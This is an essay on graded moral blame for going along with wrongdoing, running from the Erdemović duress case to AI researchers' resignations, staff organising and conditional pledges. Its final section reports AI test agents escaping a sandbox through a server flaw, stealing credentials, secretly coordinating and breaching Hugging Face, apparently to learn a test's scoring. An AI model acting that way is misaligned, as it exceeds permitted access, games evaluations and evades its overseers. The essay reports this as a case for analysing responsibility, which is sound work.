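Most of the aid workers at Goma could have gone home, but Dražen Erdemović, a private in the Bosnian Serb army, probably had no such choice. On 16 July 1995, at a farm near the Bosnian village of Pilica, he learned that buses were bringing Muslim men who had surrendered after the fall of Srebrenica, and that his unit was to shoot them. He objected. By his account, Brano Gojković, who was in charge, told him that if he felt sorry for the prisoners he could hand over his rifle and line up with them.

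Erdemović was 23 and had a wife and a nine-month-old son. He joined the firing squad and, by his own estimate, shot about 70 people. About 1,200 people died in the killings at the farm, according to the *Erdemovic appeals judgement* (1997) of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). He confessed before any investigator knew of his part, and in November 1996 the ICTY sentenced him to ten years in prison for a crime against humanity.

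### Duress as a reason for a lighter sentence

In October 1997 the appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is no complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people, although it can reduce his punishment. ICTY's *The Appeals Chamber rules that Drazen Erdemovic should enter a new plea* (1997) summarises their reasons. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, two of the majority, found that the rules of different legal systems share the general principle that a person who does something forbidden under duress is less blameworthy. But they feared that if duress were a complete defence, criminals could give their men impunity by threatening them. They also expected more resistance from a soldier than from a civilian, because the risk of dying is part of a soldier's job. They thought a court could do justice through the sentence, and in some cases impose no punishment.

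The presiding judge, Cassese (1997), argued in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* that duress could excuse even killing, under four strict conditions. The threat must be immediate and grave, and the accused must have no other adequate way to avert it. The crime must not be out of proportion to the harm threatened. The accused must also not have brought the situation on himself, for instance by knowingly joining a unit that intended to commit crimes.

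A killer can hardly ever meet the condition of proportion, since no judge can say that the killer's life was worth more than the victim's. Cassese thought he might meet it if the victims would have died whatever he did. He imagined a van driver who unwittingly brings prisoners to an execution. The killers then order the driver to shoot a prisoner or be shot himself. If he refuses, the prisoners still die and so does he. Cassese thought the law should not demand martyrdom. He also objected to a token sentence, because any conviction implies that the driver should have acted differently.

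The other dissenter, Judge Stephen, made a similar point about the old English rule that it is better to die than to kill an innocent person. The rule assumes that the innocent person will then live.

On moral blame, the dissenters have the better argument. The majority was mainly concerned with deterrence, and a rule can deter soldiers even if it is harsh on a man who broke it at gunpoint. The point about a soldier's job bears on blame, but it is weaker for Erdemović, who said he had joined the army to feed his family and had picked a sabotage unit because its work was blowing up artillery, not killing people.

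Their argument looks like the excuse that someone else would have done it, which Thompson rejects. But Erdemović would not only have saved nobody by refusing, he would also have been killed. An employee who is equally replaceable but risks only a bonus can't use the same defence.

The appeal judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty. He pleaded guilty again in January 1998, this time to a war crime. The new trial judges accepted that he "had to kill or be killed", as ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998) records, but they could treat this only as a reason for a lighter sentence. They reduced his sentence to five years, according to *Prosecutor v. Erdemović, Judgement* (1998), a case note from the American Society of International Law.

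The five-year reduction does not show exactly how much duress counted, because other factors also affected the sentence. McDonald and Vohrah considered a war crime less serious than a crime against humanity, and the prosecution and defence had jointly recommended seven years. The judges also gave him credit for his youth, his remorse and his help to investigators, which included telling them about four incidents they had not known of. They held against him the scale of the killing and the fact that he went on shooting for most of the day.

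They also noticed that Erdemović had sometimes refused. He had stopped his fellow soldiers from killing a former comrade, and he had declined to take part in another massacre, at a hall in Pilica. This shows that refusing was not always fatal, but it also supports his account of the farm. He took risks when he thought he could get away with them, so he probably had a reason for not refusing there.

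### Difficulty, sacrifice and the size of the harm

Hardly any employee faces a choice like that, but the principle McDonald and Vohrah found also applies to smaller threats. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, the philosopher Dana Nelkin (2016) argues that blame depends partly on how difficult it would have been to act rightly and how much sacrifice it would have required.

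How hard it is to refuse can differ from how much a person would lose by refusing. A nervous trainee may find it very hard to contradict a director in a meeting, although she would lose nothing by it. A confident engineer on a work visa may find it easy to say no, but then have to leave the country. Both have some excuse that a confident colleague with a secure job lacks.

Some difficulties in refusing should not reduce blame. A greedy man may find it agonising to give up a bonus, but his greed is part of what we blame him for. If it also excused him, people who cared less about others would be blamed less.

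Anyone grading blame also has to weigh what a person would have lost by refusing against the harm. Fear of dismissal is a decent excuse for a clerk who types a slightly misleading brochure, but a poor one for hiding a fault that will kill patients. The judges who convicted Irmgard Furchner, the camp typist, held that unemployment would not have excused her for staying. Courts disagreed even about the threat of being sent to a concentration camp. The Flick judges accepted the defence of necessity from some defendants, while the Krupp judges accepted it from none.

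### A formula that counts the cost

Joseph Halpern, whose earlier formula for responsibility ignored what refusing would cost, added this factor with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), they give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Bob's choice made all the difference to whether Tom lived, yet we don't usually blame him. Their formula for the blame a person deserves for not refusing is:

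Blame = δ × (N − extra cost of refusing) / N

Here δ (delta) is how much more likely the bad outcome was because the person went along instead of refusing. If refusing would have made the outcome more likely, δ is zero. The extra cost is how much worse refusing would have been for the person than going along, and it is also zero if refusing would have been better for them. The judge chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available option.

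Suppose that either of two engineers could cut the chance of a dangerous release from 90 to 50 percent by refusing to sign it off, so δ is 0.4 for both. One has savings and other job offers, so refusing would cost her 10 units. The other would lose her visa, which would cost her 80 units. Signing costs neither anything.

| N | Engineer with savings (cost 10) | Engineer on a visa (cost 80) |
|---|---|---|
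| 100 | 0.4 × 90/100 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 20/100 = 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.4 × 190/200 = 0.38 | 0.4 × 120/200 = 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 × 990/1,000 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 920/1,000 = 0.37 |

The larger N is, the less a given cost reduces blame. When N is 100, the engineer with savings is more than four times as much to blame as her colleague, but when N is 1,000 they are almost equally to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

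A critic can use that freedom to account for the gravity of the harm, which the formula otherwise leaves out because δ measures only probability. For a misleading brochure, N could be just above the highest cost, so that a serious cost of refusing excuses a person almost completely. For a fault that might kill thousands, N should be far larger. Choosing N still takes moral judgement, and reasonable people could choose differently.

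The formula also compares what a person did with every alternative and uses the highest result as the final score. Suppose the engineer on a visa could have signed and also sent the board an anonymous warning, which would have cut the chance of release by 20 percentage points at a cost of 5. When N is 100, her blame for not sending it is 0.2 × 95/100, or 0.19. This is her final score, because it is higher than the 0.08 for not refusing, for which she had a better excuse.

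The formula gives an answer like Cassese's for Erdemović, but for a doubtful reason. If the prisoners would have died anyway, δ is close to zero for their deaths, and so is his blame. But the formula would give the same score to a volunteer who could have left the squad unharmed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach a similar result in their example of fishermen who destroy a fish stock together. Each fisherman who expects the rest to overfish gets very little blame, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest blaming the fishermen as a group first and then dividing that blame among them, but leave the method to further research.

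A simpler remedy for the firing squad is to grade each man's blame for his own shooting instead of for the massacre. Whether Erdemović shot anyone depended entirely on him, so δ is 1, as it is for the volunteer. The cost of refusing then separates them, because Erdemović would have been killed and the volunteer would have lost nothing.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, risked far less by refusing than Erdemović did. In early September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

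Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave the company, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop*. Staff had to stay for six months before their shares vested, and Coxon had been there for four months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's case differs from Erdemović's in more than the consequences of refusing, because nobody had ordered Coxon to do anything plainly wrong. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried that the pressure to move fast would lead people to cut corners. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he had switched from training models to safety research a week before he resigned. His departure was therefore a protest against the industry's direction, and it can't show that the colleagues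 who stayed were knowingly taking part in a wrong.

Afterwards, at a public conversation at Stanford University, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't also given up the OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," he replied, and agreed that it was "blood money" (NDTV). He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He also said he was unsure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He said he might go back.

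Reich's question was partly about credibility, and Coxon admitted that giving up the shares would strengthen his position. Giving them up matters less for blame, because it would not undo his work at OpenAI or slow the company down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who treat cost as a reason for more praise, would give him no extra credit for a sacrifice that achieved nothing further. His own defence is less convincing, though, because a large donation to safety research might well change something.

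### Does high pay make staying worse?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure the cost of refusing by how much worse off the person would be. Some leading AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year, but losing a million counts for less if, as Young says of the privileged, the researcher can spare it. If only the amount of money mattered, these researchers would have a better excuse for not resigning than anyone else at their companies, which is absurd.

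Refusing is even easier for someone who can readily move to another job, but only if the new job is not part of the same wrong. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and then decided that neither company was acting responsibly. Someone who objects to the whole AI race has to find work outside it, probably for lower pay.

High pay can therefore remove an excuse, but it does not make innocent work blameworthy, because in the formula the cost of refusing can only reduce blame. A researcher who knows her work does wrong and has savings has much less of an excuse than a colleague who would lose a visa by refusing.

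Those who stay can reply that leaving would do less good. Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning but did not resign. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence reliably do what people intend (Nolan). If people like him reduce that risk by staying, δ is zero and they are not to blame for staying, whatever their salaries. Coxon therefore disagrees with them mainly about what leaving achieves, and by the time he spoke at Stanford he was unsure about that himself.

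The reply is more convincing for some jobs than for others. A safety researcher can plausibly say that the company would be more dangerous without her. A researcher who makes models more capable can't say the same if the danger is that they are improving too fast. She has to rely on the executives' argument that a less careful rival would take the lead. That might be true, but it is hard for one employee to check, and her high pay gives her a reason to believe it. A fair test is whether she would still find the argument convincing if a job outside the industry paid as much.

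She also has options besides resigning or carrying on as before. She could ask to move to safety research, as Coxon did, or speak publicly while keeping her job, as Hubinger and Marks did. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, so a junior employee might have more to fear from speaking out. But a well-paid senior researcher who believes the work is dangerous and has tried neither can't defend herself merely by showing that resigning would have been useless.

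In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ printed in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon urged researchers not to shrug the matter off as something that was happening anyway. At Stanford he claimed that the companies talk about slowing down only to stop large numbers of staff from leaving. If he is right, employees who threatened to leave together would have far more influence than he had alone.

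## Collective refusal by technology workers, from Project Maven to the AI staff campaigns of 2026

An AI researcher who resigns alone, as Jacob Coxon did, usually can't stop the work he objects to, but a dozen who refuse together might. So an employee can be right that refusing alone would have changed nothing, and still have to explain why she never spoke to her colleagues. Technology workers have campaigned together against their employers' projects for years, and the results give some idea of what she could have expected from a joint refusal.

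### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

In 2018 Google employees published an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to Project Maven, a contract under which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Google did not renew the contract in 2019. The organiser JS Tan, interviewed by Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, thinks the publicity forced Google to give way. But according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the data company Palantir then took over the work, and the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven.

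The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued. If the project was wrong, Google's withdrawal still mattered for blame, because nobody at Google was contributing to it any longer, though it mattered much less to people under drone surveillance.

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus in 2021, agreeing to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services for about $1.2 billion. On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against it at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale. HR News reports that Google fired about 28 people that week, and that the workers' group No Tech for Apartheid puts the eventual total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings. Some of the workers replied that many of those dismissed had not entered the offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations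 Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, but no outcome is publicly known.

Tan attributes the harsher response to executives having become fed up with being told how to run their companies. The later protesters had also gone beyond writing a letter and occupied an office. But letters have become somewhat less effective too. In early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed one against the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 at Google later asked Pichai to refuse classified work altogether, but Google still signed a classified contract with the Pentagon.

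The Nimbus organisers also had trouble establishing the facts. *Time* reported in 2024 on a draft contract to help Israel's defence ministry expand its access to Google's cloud, but found no evidence that the military used Google Cloud to choose targets. A colleague who declined to join the sit-ins could fairly say that she didn't know how the technology was being used, though she would have had less excuse for not wanting to find out.

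### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind in London. She learned about Nimbus only when Google fired the American protesters. Later, a departing colleague put her in touch with people organising a union, and she stayed for another year to help them. In February 2026 she co-organised a demonstration outside the office. In April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, saying that the company was complicit in a genocide. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

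Under the tests for accomplices, Liguori's work on power grids would hardly connect her to a military contract, even if the contract was wrong. Withdrawing that work could do little to stop the contract. Her year of organising probably gave her more influence than her resignation did, and she said afterwards that the staff should have gone on strike.

DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise in May 2026, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Meetings about voluntary recognition then failed to satisfy the staff. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a ballot whose result Google would have to respect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind's spokesman said the company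 had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by the start of December employees were preparing to vote on whether the union should negotiate for about 1,200 people.

The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let armies automate killing. British employers and unions can bargain over the allocation of work, as Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains, but neither side can usually enforce a collective agreement in court. If Google broke such an agreement, the union's last resort would be a strike.

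A right to refuse would affect how much blame individuals deserve. An engineer who now works on a weapons system against her conscience can say she is afraid of losing her job. If her employer had promised not to punish refusal, and kept that promise, she would no longer have that excuse.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

On 28 July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi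 reported 1,224 signatures the day after publication. The total later reached 1,386, which Jasmine Wang, a signatory at OpenAI, guessed was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier companies.

The statement called for the means to arrange a slowdown, not for a slowdown at that point, and nobody who signed promised to stop doing anything. This wording let people sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was needed yet, which thezvi praises, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence that anyone would refuse to work. Signing was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

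Another group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aims to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September, two days after Coxon's resignation. According to the Irish Times, she advised people who were wondering whether to leave to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

Researchers seem to have some leverage even without stopping work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. However, an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were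 also responding to political pressure, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had pushed for the industry to cooperate more on safety. Balesni had written a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that was investigating misconduct by the company's AI agents.

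OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. This account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had done this by mistake and reported it at once.

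OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

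The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If they reasonably fear for their jobs, they are less to blame for keeping quiet. Managers who know about this fear and do nothing to correct it are partly to blame for the silence.

### Does one person have a duty to organise the others?

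It seems unfair to blame someone for not doing what she could not do. If stopping a project takes twelve refusals, no single engineer can stop it, and the twelve who could are not yet a group that can make decisions. It can then look as if nobody had a duty to stop the project, although the twelve could easily have stopped it together.

The philosopher Virginia Held addressed this problem in a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* She imagined strangers in an underground train who watch one passenger attack another. None of them can safely restrain the attacker alone, but together they can. Held argued that such a collection of people can be responsible for failing to act if any reasonable person would see what to do and think it likely to work. If the right action is not obvious, they can instead be responsible for failing to form a group that could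 decide what to do.

AI staff are seldom in the position of Held's passengers, because people looking at the same test results may disagree about whether a model is dangerous and whether stopping would help. Held's claim about organising fits them better. On that view, a worried engineer should find out whether her colleagues are worried too and try to set up a way to decide together what to do. She need not begin by calling a strike.

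Philosophers disagree about who has such a duty. Stephanie Collins argued in 2013 that an unorganised collection of people can't have duties of its own, but that its members can each have a "collectivisation duty" to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) that people can have a joint obligation even before they form an organised group. On her view, each person must then think about what "we" can do as well as what "I" can do.

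Collins's version is easier to use for grading blame because it identifies something each person did or failed to do. We can ask whether the engineer raised the matter at lunch, or answered when a colleague raised it. Schwenkenbecher's version better explains why the engineer should have thought of the matter. Both philosophers avoid the conclusion that twelve people who could together have prevented a harm did nothing wrong because none of them could have prevented it alone.

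The duty to organise is only a duty to try, so an engineer who asks everyone on her team has not failed in it if they all refuse. She also doesn't have to spend every evening on a campaign that has almost no chance of success. Iris Marion Young's idea of collective ability applies because organising is much easier for someone who already belongs to a group that can act. The Coalition's creation has therefore made the duty a little more demanding for AI staff. In Britain, rules that took effect on 30 October 2026 give unions a right of access to workplaces, and ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that Prospect can now hold sessions in Google's offices.

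### What a conditional pledge commits its signer to

Even people who agree that a project is wrong may each wait for the others to act. Robert Goodin, who developed the complicity formula with Chiara Lepora, discussed this problem in *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* (2012). If a rescue takes two people and neither is willing, each can say that trying would have been pointless because the other would not have helped. Goodin answers that each should be willing to act if the other does, and that someone who was unwilling in any case can't use the other's unwillingness as an excuse.

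A conditional pledge puts this willingness in writing. In a hypothetical case, a project will stop if twelve engineers refuse to work on it. Eight have signed a pledge that reads, "I will refuse as soon as twelve of us, including me, have signed," and a ninth is deciding whether to sign.

| Signatures, including hers | What the ninth signer must do | If everyone keeps their word |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Nothing yet | The project continues, and three more signatures are needed |
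| 11 | Nothing yet | The project continues, and one more signature is needed |
| 12 | Refuse, with the other eleven | The project stops |
| 14 | Refuse, with the other thirteen | The project stops, and would stop even if two broke their word |

Her signature commits her to refusing if three more people sign, even if she has since bought a house or been offered a promotion. It does not oblige her to refuse that day or to resign. Her signing also makes the tenth engineer easier to persuade, because he can see that only two more people would be needed after him.

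If stopping the project takes twelve refusals, a pledge with only twelve signatures fails when anyone breaks it. If each signer has a 90 percent chance of keeping the pledge, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve do so is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. Otherwise, up to eleven people risk their jobs without stopping the project. With fourteen signatures, the chance that at least twelve refuse rises to about 84 percent. (Assuming independence is crude, since people are probably more likely to keep their word when they see their friends doing so.) A sensible pledge would therefore require somewhat more signatures than the number of refusals needed.

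If only nine engineers sign the pledge, they have a good answer to anyone who blames them for not stopping the project. They were ready to refuse and had told the others so. A tenth engineer who thought the project was wrong but would not sign has a weaker defence. He can't say that refusing would have been useless, because the pledge would have required him to refuse only if refusing was likely to work.

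His best reply is that signing may itself be risky. A manager who finds nine names on a list could dismiss all nine before there are twelve. The signers could reduce this danger by giving the list to a lawyer who reveals it only when it is long enough. Recruiting would then be harder, since nobody could see who had already signed, but the lawyer could still tell people how many had.

A pledge of this kind is useful only for work that is acceptable for an employee to do unless enough others refuse. It would not excuse falsifying a safety test. An engineer ordered to falsify one should refuse even if she is the only one who does and her manager can easily find someone else, as should the bookkeeper who knows what the gas is for.

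### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI employees who worry about safety should organise without waiting to form an officially recognised union. He thinks the group could call itself a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. American law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, so a company could not lawfully fire people just for belonging to the group or for planning demands together.

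His main argument is that top AI researchers are so hard to replace that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave, whereas a café can replace its striking staff. He expects this scarcity to protect the researchers better than the law does. That protection may not last, because AI that can do research could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

Alexander also thinks organised staff could make agreements that their employers can't. In his example, OpenAI's leaders want to build a model whose design is harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company built one. If they said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear the other racing ahead. This is a conditional pledge between two groups of staff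 instead of among twelve people.

He also offers an argument to employees who trust their leaders. Companies find it hard to make believable promises about safety because nobody inside can enforce them. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if a staff group would protest when it was broken.

### Labour law, antitrust and dismissal

The legal protection is limited. The National Labor Relations Act covers workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection". According to HR News, the Supreme Court accepted in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that political advocacy can qualify if it relates to employees' interests. A demand for better protection of whistleblowers probably qualifies, but a demand that Google stop selling cloud services to a foreign army is much more doubtful. Employees who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions can lose their protection against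 being fired.

Alexander accepts this and suggests choosing demands that concern both safety and work, such as the staffing of safety teams. He notes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably would not count, because it would not damage conditions at AI companies more than it damaged everything else. He also acknowledges that companies may hire replacements during a lawful strike and then have no jobs left for the strikers.

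He argues that agreements between groups of workers get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. But he admits that his example, a strike across two companies, might be on the edge of legality, particularly if it looked like a private deal between the two chief executives. He would welcome it anyway, because he expects any penalties to be weak and the publicity to be good. That risk may be acceptable for a researcher with millions of dollars and a lawyer, but someone who could lose her visa has good reason to be more careful, and others shouldn't blame her for it.

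The dismissals at OpenAI also weaken Alexander's argument from scarcity. He believes the company's accusations were probably false, which OpenAI disputes, but either way it was prepared to lose three specialists at once. His claim that companies are reluctant to fire *dozens* could still be true. But a staff organisation has to begin with two or three people, who are much easier to fire, and secret pledges help most at this stage.

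### Rivals who carry on and colleagues who disagree

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff both refused to build the new design, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it. Alexander concedes this, but thinks an agreement between two groups of staff could become a standard for the industry or a starting point for governments. Maven is a reason for some caution, because when Google withdrew, another contractor took over and no new standard followed. As with a chief executive who pauses alone, the objection about rivals matters less if the staff fear harm to their own model's users than if they fear the race.

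A deeper objection is that people at the AI companies disagree about the risk. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* cites an Axios report that researchers and executives at the leading companies are divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Liguori said that many colleagues at DeepMind accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign even the mild July statement, although some may not have seen it or may have been afraid to sign.

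A person who has looked carefully at the evidence and thinks her company's work does good has no duty to organise against it. Goodin's argument applies only to people who think the rescue is needed. She may still have a duty to listen to colleagues who disagree.

Organised employees can also be wrong. Brookings recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back. People who thought the board was right will not see this as a success for worker power. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The complaint is self-interested, but nobody elected the researchers, and a few dozen people who can halt a company's work should be able to explain their reasons to everyone else. This is another argument for Held's modest duty to form a group that can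 deliberate, rather than a duty to strike.

### Who should go first

People who are hard to replace have a greater duty to organise. Curi reports that competition for top researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their threats to leave therefore carry more weight. An investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep such people. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way to objections partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

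Colleagues will also pay more attention to a warning from a team leader trusted for her good judgement than to one from someone who often predicts disaster. If she is worried but says nothing, they may take her silence to mean that nothing is wrong. She therefore has a stronger duty to speak than someone whose silence nobody would notice.

Employees who already know about a danger can also start organising against it sooner. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to outsiders. An informed employee who can't talk to a journalist can usually still discuss the problem with colleagues who are allowed to see the same results.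 But being well informed does not always make an employee safer. Korbak knew a great deal about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents because of his work with METR, and by his account OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

The first few people to sign a pledge take the greatest risk and do the most to make later signatures possible. It would be unfair to leave that to an intern on a temporary visa when a senior researcher with savings shares her concerns. If he won't sign first, he is considerably more to blame than she is. She can contribute by signing tenth or eleventh, after he has signed.

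## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: grading roles from intern to chief executive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do it. The breach is useful for thinking about blame because some OpenAI employees had seen agents misbehaving weeks earlier, and there were several chances to stop the tests. The published reports describe the work of teams and seldom include what any one person knew or decided, so they are a good basis for grading the roles in such a company but not OpenAI's actual employees.

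### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to its technical report of August 2026, the agents worked in a closed environment without direct internet access, and some safeguards were off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software from a shared server, where they also left one another notes. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login details, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

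MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that more than 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

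Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, the tests for accomplices and the measure of shared purpose in Lepora and Goodin's formula are of little use here, and any blame would have to be for recklessness or negligence.

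### Who noticed what

Staff saw signs of trouble several times before the break-in. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents getting forbidden internet access | Not stated | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the tests and the message board | Advice that the run need not stop | On-call response staff |
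| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the server | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found | Incident responders |
| 7 July | Nothing new | The cyber tests resumed | Not stated |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity linked to the tests | OpenAI stopped the tests | Responders, then teams across the company |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That seems fair for May and June. In July the responders acted within a day, but they seem to have treated the takeover more as a server weakness than as a sign of what the agents would try next.

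On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Yet on-call staff had linked suspicious activity to the board on 27 June. Perhaps the on-call staff didn't pass this on, or they did and nobody read it, or passing it on was nobody's job. Each possibility would put the blame on a different person, and OpenAI does not say which is true.

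Its report also does not say who decided to resume the tests on 7 July. Teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the company understood the scale of the breach, but the account of the earlier warnings does not indicate whether the chief executive or the board had heard about them.

The outside investigators had the narrower task of examining what the agents did and how they reasoned (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of the three work for the non-profit METR, and all three spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. MeriTalk notes that they did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour or review the company's own investigation. They therefore neither cleared nor condemned any employee. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry would need, among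 other things, the ability to interview staff.

Senator Josh Hawley wrote that there was evidence "OpenAI knew" the agents were exhibiting rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. The on-call staff knew something of the kind, but the leaders who handled incidents apparently knew less. The claim that the company knew combines what different employees knew. Judge Hebert did the same when he imagined one person with all of Farben's knowledge. This can be fair criticism of a company, but it can't show that any particular employee was reckless.

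### The official inquiries

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called the decision to continue testing "reckless". Members of the House had already asked for internal logs by 24 August. They received only some of the logs, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). One member, Greg Casar, complained that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the records.

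The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents. A source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the agency also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

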